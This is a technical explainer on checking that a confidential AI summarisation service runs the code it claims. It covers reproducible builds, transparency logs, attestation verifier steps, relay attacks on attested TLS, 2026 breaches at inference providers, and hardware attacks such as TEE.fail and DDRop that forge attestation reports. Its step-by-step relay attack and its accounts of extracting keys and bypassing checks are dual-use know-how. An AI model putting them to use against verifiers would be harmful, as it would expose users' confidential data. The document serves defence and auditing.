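A reviewer can check the source code for a function that saves documents or a forgotten debug option. But publishing the code doesn't show that the machine runs a program built from it. The provider could publish a clean summariser, then add three lines that copy every document and build the live image from the altered version.

A reproducible build rules this out, because anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets the same image, bit for bit. A reviewer can therefore build the summariser and compute the reference values without the provider's help.

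Ordinary builds rarely produce the same image twice from the same source code. Compilers and packaging tools often write the current time or a directory name into their output, and they may add files in whatever order the disk returns them. A build may also download the latest version of a library, which may have changed since the last build. These differences are usually harmless, but even a different date changes the image's hash completely, so a reviewer can't tell from the hashes alone whether two images differ by a date or a backdoor. To make the hashes match, the builder sets a fixed date, sorts the files and pins every library and tool to one exact version by its hash.

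Without a reproducible build, the reviewer has to trust whoever built the image. An outside build service can sign a statement that it made a certain image from a certain version of the source. This is better than the provider's word, although someone who broke into the service could sign a false statement. Even with a reproducible build, the build tools need review, because a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor will insert it into everyone's build, and all the hashes will match.

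### A public log of releases

Even with public source and a reproducible build, the provider could prepare a second version for one customer. It could send the clinic an image that saves documents, with a matching reference value. The clinic's check would pass, and nobody else would see that image.

To prevent this, the provider can enter each release in a public, append-only transparency log, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute. The clinic's software then refuses any machine whose measurement isn't in the log. The provider would then have to log the special version too, and auditors could see that its entry had no published source.

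The log is a hash tree like Modelwrap's, with releases in place of blocks of weights. If four releases have the hashes h1 to h4, the root is:

`root = H( H(h1 || h2) || H(h3 || h4) )`

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the log contains the third release, the operator sends the clinic h4 and H(h1 || h2). The clinic combines these with h3 and checks that the result equals the signed root. Such a proof takes about 10 hashes for a log of 1,000 releases and about 20 for a log of a million. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, so the operator can't delete one unnoticed.

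A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show the clinic one that nobody else sees. Independent observers can catch this by comparing signed roots collected from many places.

The log records evidence of a bad release but doesn't prevent one, so somebody has to inspect it. That evidence can also help after a breach. Miller describes public logs that keep past attestation reports as well as code changes, so that an auditor can check what ran on a given day. But nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log when researchers find a flaw in an old release, so verifiers need a separate list of releases to refuse.

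### Source code that only auditors see

Some providers will show their source only to auditors they choose. The auditor should then build the image on its own machines and publish the resulting measurement with a statement of what it checked. An auditor who reads the code in the provider's office and accepts the provider's hash has no evidence that the hash matches the code.

The public log still works, because its entries are only hashes. Customers can see that a new release exists and whether an auditor has signed it. They can't check the auditor's work, though, and the provider usually chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Customers' software could require signatures from two unrelated auditors, perhaps one appointed by each of two rival states, so that one careless or dishonest auditor couldn't approve a bad release alone.

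Urgent updates are harder to handle. If someone discloses a serious flaw in the inference engine, the provider may have to replace the engine within hours, before the auditor can review the new image. Customers then have to choose between a reviewed program with a known flaw and a repaired one that no outsider has read. If the source is public, outsiders can at least read what changed between the two versions.

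The summariser's provider can reduce the problem by publishing everything except the weights and perhaps the system prompt, neither of which can weaken the three limits.

### The breaches of November 2026

In November 2026, several incidents tested this chain on real services. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a study by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, which put unique web links and fake credentials into about two million prompts between July and November, then watched for anyone who used them. It found that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag.

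OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to many such providers. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). As of 1 December, it had not named the three providers, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter links to an incident report from Phala, and Miller writes that Phala was apparently one of the three.

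Phala runs models only inside TEEs, so its customers had reason to think an intruder couldn't read their prompts. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed this protection. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which is outside the TEE. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode.

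Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Reading the source would not have been enough, because someone also had to check that the mode was off on the live servers and refuse to send prompts if it was on. Miller adds that most of Phala's traffic had come through OpenRouter, roughly 40 to 75 billion tokens daily in the month before it stopped on 11 November. Most people whose prompts Phala handled had therefore probably never seen an attestation report.

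One of the three removed providers was apparently a TEE provider, although TEE providers carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's tokens. Three cases are too few to show that TEE services are less secure than others.

Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the interface for managing customers' confidential virtual machines. Before Phala fixed it on 1 June, an attacker used it to add a start-up script to some of those machines. The script may have read decrypted environment variables, which often contain passwords, so Phala told the affected customers to replace both the machines and the secrets. A customer could have noticed the script only if the measurement covered it and someone requested a new report after the change.

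The attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's TEE at some point between 6 and 8 November. The company uses SGLang, an open-source inference engine with an administrative route for updating a model's weights. That route should require a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI's configuration files had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let an outside request reach an administrative route.

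NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have watched requests on that server on 8 November, including confidential ones. The attacker also reached other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved data, including chat histories, from 18 agents that ran outside the TEE. Logs exposed the API keys of two more customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from its discontinued chat product. It replaced its credentials and fixed SGLang on every server. The report attributes the incident to the SGLang vulnerability and doesn't mention the missing password or the flaw in the proxy.

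A correct attestation report would not have shown anything wrong, because the server had loaded the software and configuration that NEAR AI had published. teemoon, an outside company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published a review of every NEAR AI image since July. It noted in August that SGLang's control routes had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected those routes from outside requests. It missed the flaw in the proxy and did not notice that one of the routes could run code.

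A problem like this is easy to put off fixing, since the missing password did no harm while the proxy worked. A stricter reviewer would reject the image anyway, but an app that rejected it would cut its own users off from the service. The summariser's builder can avoid this choice by leaving administrative routes out of the image. A route for updating weights would also undermine the claim about which model is running, because someone could use it to replace the verified weights in GPU memory without changing any register.

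Venice resells access to models that run in other companies' TEEs, and it offers end-to-end encryption, so its servers should only pass on text they can't read. The TEE encrypts each answer to a key that arrives with the request. In Venice's format, which NEAR AI designed, that key travels outside the encrypted part, in a field that Venice's server rewrites on every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into that server, could substitute their own key and read the answers.

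A security researcher known as KTibow reported the weakness. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed it. They may have missed it because the weakness could be exploited without any malfunction in the protected machine. The machine encrypted each answer correctly, but to a key supplied by a party that the encryption was supposed to exclude. The summariser's answers can contain the most sensitive facts in a medical file, so the clinic's software should put its key inside the encrypted request.

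### What a reviewer should look for

Miller's basic method is to collect the attestation evidence and look for any place where the host could change what runs, or what it can reach, without the evidence changing. The NEAR AI and Venice cases are reasons to ask the same about outsiders and resellers. For the summariser, the main questions would be:

| Where to look | What to ask | Where it went wrong |
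|---|---|---|
| Developer modes | Does the report show when one is on, and does the clinic's software then refuse to connect? | Phala, November |
| Start-up scripts and environment variables | Who can supply them, and which register covers them? | Phala, June |
| Administrative routes | Does the service need them, and what protects them if the proxy fails? | NEAR AI |
| Fields outside the encryption | Who can change them, and what does the measured code do with them? | Venice |
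| Writable files | Can a file that arrives after measurement change what a program does? | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |

No reviewer can read everything in the trusted computing base. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a small server image uses only a fraction of them. The base also includes the GPU driver and the inference engine with its libraries. In practice, reviewers rely on other people's work for the common components and concentrate on what is specific to the service, such as its start-up code, its configuration and the program that decrypts requests.

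Common components can have serious flaws too. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, lists several in SGLang, including ones that expose API keys, leak a model's weights or let an attacker run code.

### Who does the reviewing

Professional auditors have found serious problems in attested services. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) covers the system Meta built to run AI features such as message summaries on AMD and NVIDIA hardware. The auditors found 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees.

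Cure53 (2026), a Berlin security firm, attacked ExpressVPN's AI service, which also uses TEEs, and read its code. One minor finding was a lack of forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key can decrypt traffic they recorded earlier.

An audit of a shared component can help every service that uses it. CERT.UG, a Ugandan computer security team, describes a critical flaw that X41 Security found while auditing the source code of vLLM, the engine that Tinfoil also uses. The flaw let outsiders use a model without the required key. It was present in every version from 0.3.0 to 0.21, though a standards-compliant proxy in front of the server blocked the attack. The hash of an image containing version 0.21 did not change when the flaw became public on 2 June 2026, so verifiers had to learn from another source to stop accepting that image.

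Smaller providers get much less professional attention. NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encrypted service all depend on software called dstack. The firm zkSecurity audited dstack in 2025, but according to Miller there have been no other professional audits of the software these companies use. An audit also covers only the version the auditors saw, whereas teemoon has reviewed dozens of NEAR AI images as they came out.

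Volunteers and other outsiders filled part of the gap by reporting Phala's bypass mode, NEAR AI's missing password and Venice's replaceable key, but each report depended on someone choosing to look. The four earlier reviews of Venice show that several people reading the same code can miss the same flaw, so a customer shouldn't treat four approvals as four independent tests.

Bug bounties could pay for more of this work. Apple paid $150,000 for a report of the flaw in its log settings, but Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bounty programme that covers its service.

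AI models could do the most repetitive part of the review, comparing each new image with the last and listing every new file, variable and open route. Attackers already use AI. Miller describes a recent wave of AI-assisted exploits and research aimed at inference providers, and The Hacker News reports that one of the intruders Dragos tracked used an AI-driven attack tool, though only to check that stolen keys still worked. There is less evidence on how well AI reviewers find design faults like Venice's. The overseer of 200 new services a day can hardly manage without AI reviewers, but a model may overlook the same mistakes it makes when writing code, so people should still read the shared outer layer.

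Dragos's planted secrets offer a check that requires no source code. The clinic could upload an invented medical file containing a unique web link and watch for visits to the link. The Hacker News reports that one Chinese AI lab fetched the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. OpenRouter is adapting the method to test providers continuously. Such tests have to run for a long time, because in one case someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. They also detect only readers who use the secret, so a provider that stored every document but never opened the links would pass.

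## Checking the evidence and tying it to the connection

Once reviewers have published reference values for the summariser, the clinic's software can check the machine before each upload. It has to confirm that the evidence is genuine, that the evidence matches those values, and that the medical file will go to the machine that produced it.

### The verifier's seven steps

The verifier should take these steps in order and send nothing confidential until all of them pass:

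1. Send a new random nonce, which the signed report must cover. Without one, the provider could replay a report from before it changed the software.
2. Check the signature and follow the certificate chain to the chip maker's root certificate. The verifier needs its own copy of the root, because a forger can make up a whole chain. If it skips this step, anybody can type the right hashes into a file and pass.
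3. Check that the chip maker hasn't revoked any of the certificates, and compare the firmware versions with its current list. Otherwise a genuine chip would pass even if attackers already knew how to break its firmware.
4. Confirm that debug mode is off. Otherwise the host may be able to read the medical file in memory.
5. Compare every measurement with its reference value. In the Intel example, a verifier that skipped RTMR2 could miss a different root hash for the weights, and one that skipped RTMR3 could miss a different summariser program.
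6. Check the GPU's report, including its debug setting and whether confidential mode is active. Without this step, the host could attach a GPU with altered firmware.
7. Confirm that the encryption key in use belongs to the attested machine. Otherwise someone could show the clinic a genuine machine's report and receive the file themselves.

A check must fail if the value it looks for is missing. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a flaw that Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, disclosed in August. The platform's software could accept an AMD report even if the user-data field, where step 7 looks for the key, was empty. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

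### Who appraises the evidence

In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party or its agent checks the raw evidence. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to a third party and gets a signed token, which it shows to customers. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the company uses the background-check model with AMD processors and the passport model with Intel processors.

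For AMD machines, a program called the Cohere OHTTP proxy runs in the customer's own environment. It sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence, checks AMD's certificate chain and applies the approved policy. An NVIDIA service appraises the GPU's evidence, and the proxy checks the signature on the verdict. The customer relies on an outside verifier only for the GPU, but must also trust the proxy, because a proxy that approved everything would make the procedure worthless. A customer who distrusts Cohere therefore needs somebody to review the proxy too.

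For Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority sends the challenge, appraises the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. The token contains the name and hash of the policy Intel applied. A verifier that checked only Intel's signature could accept a token issued under a laxer policy. Intel also offers proof that the programs that produced a token ran unmodified inside its own enclaves. This helps against a rogue operator of the service, though the customer still has to trust Intel's hardware.

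A token is easier for a small clinic to check, but the nonce came from Intel, so the clinic has to rely on the token's expiry time for freshness. Cohere limits the risk by tying the machine's encryption key to the evidence. If the host restarts the machine with other software, that software won't have the private key and can't decrypt requests meant for the original software.

Cohere's documentation also describes the machine's image, container policy and workload as open source and reproducibly built, which is more than the company offered at launch. Customers or their auditors should therefore be able to work out the reference values for step 5 themselves.

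### Old firmware and repeated checks

Step 3 doesn't always give a clear answer. Intel's verification data can give a platform the status "OutOfDate", which means the signature is valid but the platform's firmware is older than Intel's current version. Some verification software returns this status as a warning beside a valid signature, so a program that ignores the warning may treat the result as a pass.

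A cloud company with thousands of servers can't restart them all on the day an update comes out, so a clinic that refused every outdated machine could lose the service for weeks. But if the clinic accepts them all, a hostile host operator can deliberately stay on old firmware and exploit a published flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, advises keeping firmware current and checking its version in the report, but sets no deadline.

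A sensible rule depends on the flaw and on whom the clinic distrusts. Intel lists the security advisories that apply to an outdated platform. If one of them describes a way for the host to read memory or extract keys, a clinic that distrusts the host operator should refuse the platform immediately. For less serious flaws, it might allow 30 days. The clinic should set the limit in the verifier's policy beforehand, so that nobody has to decide during an outage.

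Each new connection needs its own check. Repeating the check every minute on the same connection would achieve little, because the boot measurements don't change while the machine runs. But the verifier's own information can change, since a chip maker may revoke a certificate or a reviewer may withdraw approval of an image. The clinic could close each connection after an hour, or sooner if one of its lists changes. Hourly checks would take very little time.

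### Attested TLS

Step 7 has caused the most trouble in practice. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, starts with an exchange of messages called the handshake. The client and server each send a one-time public value, which lets both of them, but not an eavesdropper, compute a shared secret. The server also signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the documents.

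An ordinary TLS certificate identifies a domain name but not the software behind it. Attested TLS adds an attestation report. In a common design, the TEE generates the server's key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report's user-data field. As long as the private key stays inside the TEE, no other machine can use it to complete the handshake.

Researchers have found two kinds of attack on such designs. In one, a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the clinic's connection to a different machine that runs the approved summariser. The measurements still match because they identify the software, not where it runs. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, treats diversion as a threat only when an attacker can physically attack the other machine, which an attacker who owns it could easily do.

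In a relay attack, the clinic's connection ends at the attacker's computer, which forwards evidence from a genuine machine. Suppose the report covers the clinic's nonce and the server's public key, and the attacker has a copy of the matching private key:

1. The clinic opens a connection and sends its nonce. The attacker intercepts the connection and carries out the key exchange in the summariser's place.
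2. The attacker opens another connection to the real summariser and sends it the same nonce.
3. The summariser returns a genuine report that covers the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the clinic and signs the clinic's handshake with the copied private key.
5. The clinic's checks all pass, and it sends the medical file to the attacker, who can forward it to the summariser and return the real summary so that nothing seems wrong.

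### Seven bindings that do not stop relaying

Sardar and colleagues studied designs that send the evidence during the handshake. They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. None prevented relaying. An August version of the draft, Sardar's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), gives the result for each binding. The last three columns show which of the connection's secrets the evidence is tied to.

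| What the evidence covers | Where it appears | Shared secret | Handshake keys | Document keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, original design | No | No | No |
| Client's attestation nonce | No named system | No | No | No |
| Early exporter, a value both sides compute early in the handshake | No named system | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | No named system | No | No | No |
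| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named system | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, Meta's updated design | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | A proposed internet standard, since withdrawn | Yes | No | No |
| Sardar's proposed improvement | No named system | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column matters most because it concerns the keys that encrypt the medical file. In TLS 1.3, the current version, both sides derive these keys from the shared secret and a hash of the handshake messages, up to and including the server's last one. The evidence is in one of those messages, so to be tied to the keys, it would have to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself. Sardar concludes that it may be impossible for any design of this type to tie the evidence to these keys without extra assumptions.

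According to NIST's entry for CVE-2026-33697, an attacker must extract the server's private TLS key before exploiting the vulnerability. The possible methods it lists are physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks, which exploit how processors run instructions ahead of time. Sardar and colleagues add weak randomness and cloned machines, either of which could produce a key that an attacker can predict or that another machine shares. *TEE Anchor* argues that, under stricter assumptions about the hardware and software, only a physical attack would leak the key.

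An attacker who can extract a key from a TEE's memory may also be able to read documents there. But after a single leak of the key, the attacker can intercept files elsewhere until the provider replaces it. Ordinary TLS has the same weakness when an attacker steals a server's key, and attested TLS was supposed to do better. Replacing the key often, such as daily, would at least shorten how long a stolen copy works.

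The vulnerability's severity score is 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for attacks on the hardware and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is a little misleading because two of the hardware attacks they list have no score.

### Vendors' fixes and attestation after the handshake

The CVE entry covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and listed no patch when it came out in March 2026. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI accepts the finding and says Contrast and Meta's Private Processing are also vulnerable. Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's system extensively, but Sardar (2026) notes in a March presentation that the review did not use formal methods.

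Edgeless Systems published its own advisory in July. Privasys, another vendor, archived two of its implementations in September and moved to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues' September draft still classifies Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Meta's updated design covers the server's public key, but the ProVerif analysis shows that this doesn't prevent relaying once the private key has leaked.

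Attestation after the handshake avoids the circular dependency, because the document keys already exist when the machine produces its evidence. In the design that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented in March, the client sends a nonce over the finished connection, and the server computes:

```
connection value = exporter(connection's secrets, nonce)
user data        = H(public key || connection value)
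```

An exporter is a TLS function that derives a new value from a connection's secrets, and both ends get the same result. A relay attack uses two connections, one from the clinic to the attacker and one from the attacker to the summariser, and each produces a different value. The summariser's report covers the value from its own connection, which doesn't match the clinic's, so the clinic's check fails even if the attacker has the private key. The clinic can also repeat the check later without reconnecting.

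*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a way to run the check alongside an ordinary handshake. A client-side gate lets the first message through, then holds back everything else, including the document. Meanwhile, the server produces evidence about its contribution to that connection's key exchange. If the evidence fails the check, the gate discards the messages it held back. The TLS messages don't change, so existing services could adopt the method more easily.

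*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting the machine first and giving it a secret only if it passes. The parties then use that secret to set up their connection. This stops a machine that never received the secret, but a leaked copy would let an attacker impersonate the service, much as a leaked TLS key does. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a confidential computing company that sells this approach.

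The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)'s SEAT working group is meant to produce a standard. Its charter, in *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the work to TLS 1.3, requires support for fresh evidence on each connection and calls for formal analysis alongside the specification. As of 20 September 2026, the group had adopted only a draft on use cases and security goals and had not chosen a protocol, according to the IETF's list of documents.

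Two of the proposals compete directly. The post-handshake design reached its fourth revision on 19 September. Sheffer's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) instead sends evidence during the handshake and adds later checks for long connections. Sardar found that its sixth revision still allowed relaying, and a seventh followed on 20 September. Sardar promotes the post-handshake design and so has a stake in the outcome, but the ProVerif models are public and several IETF participants have reproduced the results. Until the group decides, the summariser's builder would do better to attest after the handshake.

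### Services behind a router or reseller

A router such as OpenRouter ends the customer's TLS connection and opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read a medical file and alter its summary, even if the summariser runs in a TEE.

If the summariser supports it, the clinic can encrypt the file to the attested machine's key before sending it, so that the router cannot read it. Cohere's load balancers handle only encrypted requests for the same reason. The reply also needs protection, because a reseller that can replace the clinic's key, as Venice's server could, can read it.

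Many providers offer no attestation, but a router can still prove what it does with the data. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a router whose data path runs in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, in software that never handles the text. Inside, 851 lines of code forward requests and answers unchanged, and only to destinations listed in the measured image.

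A small program on the customer's side checks the enclave's signature, debug setting, measurement, nonce and certificate before it sends any text. Xie and colleagues contrast this with other attested gateways, whose customers can check the evidence only after sending their data, so a failed check cannot protect a medical file they have already sent.

The researchers first confirmed that an ordinary router could rewrite an AI agent's commands, substitute malicious software packages, make these changes only under chosen conditions, and scan requests for secrets. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests and 183 milliseconds to a 4 MB request. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds.

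AEGIS doesn't hide the size and timing of messages, which an observer can sometimes use to reconstruct parts of a streamed answer. It also doesn't attest the provider, so a clinic that used it to reach the summariser would know that its file arrived unchanged, but not which model read the file or whether the provider kept a copy. Xie and colleagues suggest that a router could require attestation from the next machine in the chain, but their prototype doesn't do this yet.

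### A completed check of the summariser

Suppose the clinic connects directly to the summariser, which runs on Intel TDX with one B200 GPU and attests after the handshake. The user-data field in its TDX report holds a hash of the nonce, the GPU's report, the server's public key and the connection value. The machine sends these four inputs with the TDX report so the verifier can check each one separately. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

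| Check | Expected | Received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Chain ends at Intel's root | Chain ends at Intel's root | Pass |
| Revocation and firmware | Nothing revoked, UpToDate | Nothing revoked, UpToDate | Pass |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | Pass |
| User data | Hash of the four inputs | Same hash | Pass |
| Nonce | 7d20…c418 | 7d20…c418 | Pass |
| TDX module | 18fa…6b02 | 18fa…6b02 | Pass |
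| MRTD, firmware | a91c…0733 | a91c…0733 | Pass |
| RTMR0, host's configuration | 40be…d96f | 40be…d96f | Pass |
| RTMR1, kernel | e655…1a80 | e655…1a80 | Pass |
| RTMR2, command line and ramdisk | 0c7f…b2e4 | 0c7f…b2e4 | Pass |
| RTMR3, program and settings | 93d1…5f2a | 93d1…5f2a | Pass |
| GPU's report | One genuine B200, confidential mode on, debug off | Same | Pass |
| Server's public key | b84e…2c19 | b84e…2c19 | Pass |
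| Connection value | 5be8…9107 | c307…4ad5 | **Fail** |

The verifier should refuse to send the file, even though 13 of the 14 checks passed. The report is genuine and fresh, so a machine with the approved summariser did answer the nonce. But it answered over a different connection, and the clinic's own connection appears to end somewhere else.

Because the public key matches, whoever completed the handshake at the other end must be able to sign with the summariser's private key. This rules out a security appliance on the clinic's own network, which would have had to use a different key. An attacker may have extracted the summariser's key, or the provider may have carelessly copied it to a load balancer outside the TEE. The code that computes the connection value may also have a bug.

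The clinic can't tell these cases apart, so it should report the mismatch and treat the key as compromised until the provider has found the cause and generated a new key inside the TEE. If the evidence had covered only the nonce and the public key, as in Contrast and Cocos AI 0.8.2, every check would have passed and the clinic would have uploaded the file.

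## When the hardware's signature can be forged

The clinic's verifier relies on valid signatures coming only from genuine chips that accurately report what they loaded. If someone extracts the signing key, or makes a genuine chip sign a false measurement, the verifier will accept a report about software that isn't running.

The danger is greater when a provider is proving something about itself. A hospital that keeps its own data on a rented server mainly fears the cloud company's staff, who would have to get past guards and risk their jobs. The summariser's provider has a reason to cheat and may own the machine, in which case it can open the case at any time. Even a provider that normally rents from a cloud company could buy one server for the purpose, because an ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless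 TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone who ran that firmware on Intel hardware at home would get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

Chip makers mostly don't promise to stop such an owner. *Proof of Cloud* explains that Intel's and AMD's memory encryption guards against passive physical attacks, such as analysing memory chips offline. Both companies' guarantees exclude active tampering with the connection between the processor and its memory.

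### Attacks through the memory slots

Since 2025, researchers have shown that this kind of tampering is cheap. In each attack below, the attacker already controls the server's software and fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory | What the researchers obtained | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | An attestation key for Intel SGX, a TEE that isolates single programs | Under $1,000 |
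| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel, and a way to plant backdoors in AMD virtual machines | About $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | An attestation key from fully updated Intel machines | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | A false launch measurement in a valid Intel report | $159 |

The first two attacks work only on DDR4, the memory in older servers. The Ritual essay reports that WireTap took less than 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers then used a forged report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received the secret value that the network's machines share.

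*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that the problem also affects current hardware. Server TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, so someone who records the encrypted traffic can't read it directly but can recognise repeated values. The researchers used the repetitions to work out a key. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this weakness but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB.

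The key came from machines that Intel rated "UpToDate", so a clinic that refused all outdated firmware would still have accepted them. The researchers could use the key to sign reports with any content on any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU work without TEE protection, by presenting evidence from a GPU in another machine. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives the time needed as three minutes, while the Ritual essay gives it as about 15 minutes.

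AMD's attestation key never enters main memory, so TEE.fail did not capture it. The researchers instead extracted a signing key from a program inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. An attacker who extracted the summariser's TLS key in the same way could relay the clinic's connection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can forge a report without stealing an attestation key. An interposer discards chosen writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't help, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement (MRTD) with that of a legitimate machine and obtained a valid report. Forging MRTD is enough to make the other registers match too, because the attacker's firmware can submit the approved hashes to them.

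They also switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting, so later reports looked normal. This second attack works only with TDX's default memory protection. Intel's stronger optional mode prevents it but does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own machine.

DDRop requires brief physical access to the machine once, after which the attacker works entirely in software. The machine's owner can get that access at any time. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get it, including data-centre technicians, people who handle the hardware during delivery, and authorities that can legally demand access.

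Chip makers have not promised fixes for the 2025 attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* notice (2025) keeps them outside the company's threat model, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm took the same position on Battering RAM. NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with a processor update, so servers already in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

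### Attacks that need only software

TEEs are supposed to withstand a host operator who controls the software but never opens the case, so chip makers do repair flaws of this kind. AMD has had several to deal with:

- *RMPocalypse*, from October 2025, used a single 8-byte overwrite during start-up to forge attestation values and turn on debug mode.
- Fabricked misdirected data inside the processor, with similar results. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware fixes for it on some Zen 5 products.
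- *Mior* (2026), published in September, corrupts the same internal routing in a new way and can again forge valid reports.
- *SKYFALL*, from November 2026, lets the host recover data from a confidential virtual machine through traces left in the processor's cache.

Once AMD has repaired a flaw, a verifier can refuse older firmware, but this works only if the version in the report is true. AMD tries to guarantee that by giving each firmware version a different secret for its signing key. In simplified form:

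```
secret for version 255    = the chip's root seed
secret for version v - 1  = H(secret for version v)
```

Firmware at version 20 can compute the secret for version 19 by hashing its own, but it can't compute the secret for version 21 without inverting the hash. Outdated firmware therefore can't be passed off as a newer version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The seed let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, both of which the machine's owner has.

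AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first part of this a legacy attack that firmware has blocked since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second part, AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depends on the first. But an owner can still roll the firmware back to a version from before the fix, extract the seed and then sign as the latest version. No update can replace the seed, because it is part of the chip.

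A clinic that distrusts the machine's owner should therefore refuse all Milan processors. Asad and colleagues describe a separate intermediate certificate for each AMD processor family, so a verifier can tell which family signed a report.

A host can also mislead the verifier without forging anything. At start-up, it gives the virtual machine a set of tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the kernel runs. If the measurements leave out the tables, the host can use them to run its own code in the machine without changing the values the verifier checks. According to the Ritual essay, Intel's virtual firmware can measure the tables into RTMR0, so the summariser's builder should make sure that it does.

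### A forged report from the summariser

Suppose the summariser's provider extracts an attestation key from one Intel server, then runs the service on ordinary machines. All four of its claims are now false, because the service uses the 35 GB version of the model, saves every document, searches the web for names in the summaries and sends error reports to another company.

The clinic's 14 checks would still pass. The signature leads back to Intel's root because Intel certified the key before the provider extracted it. The provider fills in the approved measurements, copies the clinic's nonce and attaches a report from a genuine B200 in another machine. The connection value, which would otherwise expose a relay, also matches because the provider can sign the value from the clinic's own connection.

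Publishing the source code and logging each release don't help, because the provider is running a different program from the one the reviewers read. Planted secrets like the ones Dragos used might still catch the provider, since they don't depend on the hardware.

One compromised machine can be enough to produce false attestation reports for a large service. A provider with an extracted key can sign reports for all its servers. A machine altered with DDRop could do much the same, because its owner controls the user-data field in the reports it signs.

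### Proof that the machine is in a known data centre

One defence is to prove that the machine is somewhere its owner can't tamper with it. *Proof of Cloud* does this with the TPM, a second security chip in the server. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM's evidence and the CPU's report come from the same physical machine. A provider with a stolen Intel key and a server on its own premises would still lack a certified TPM.

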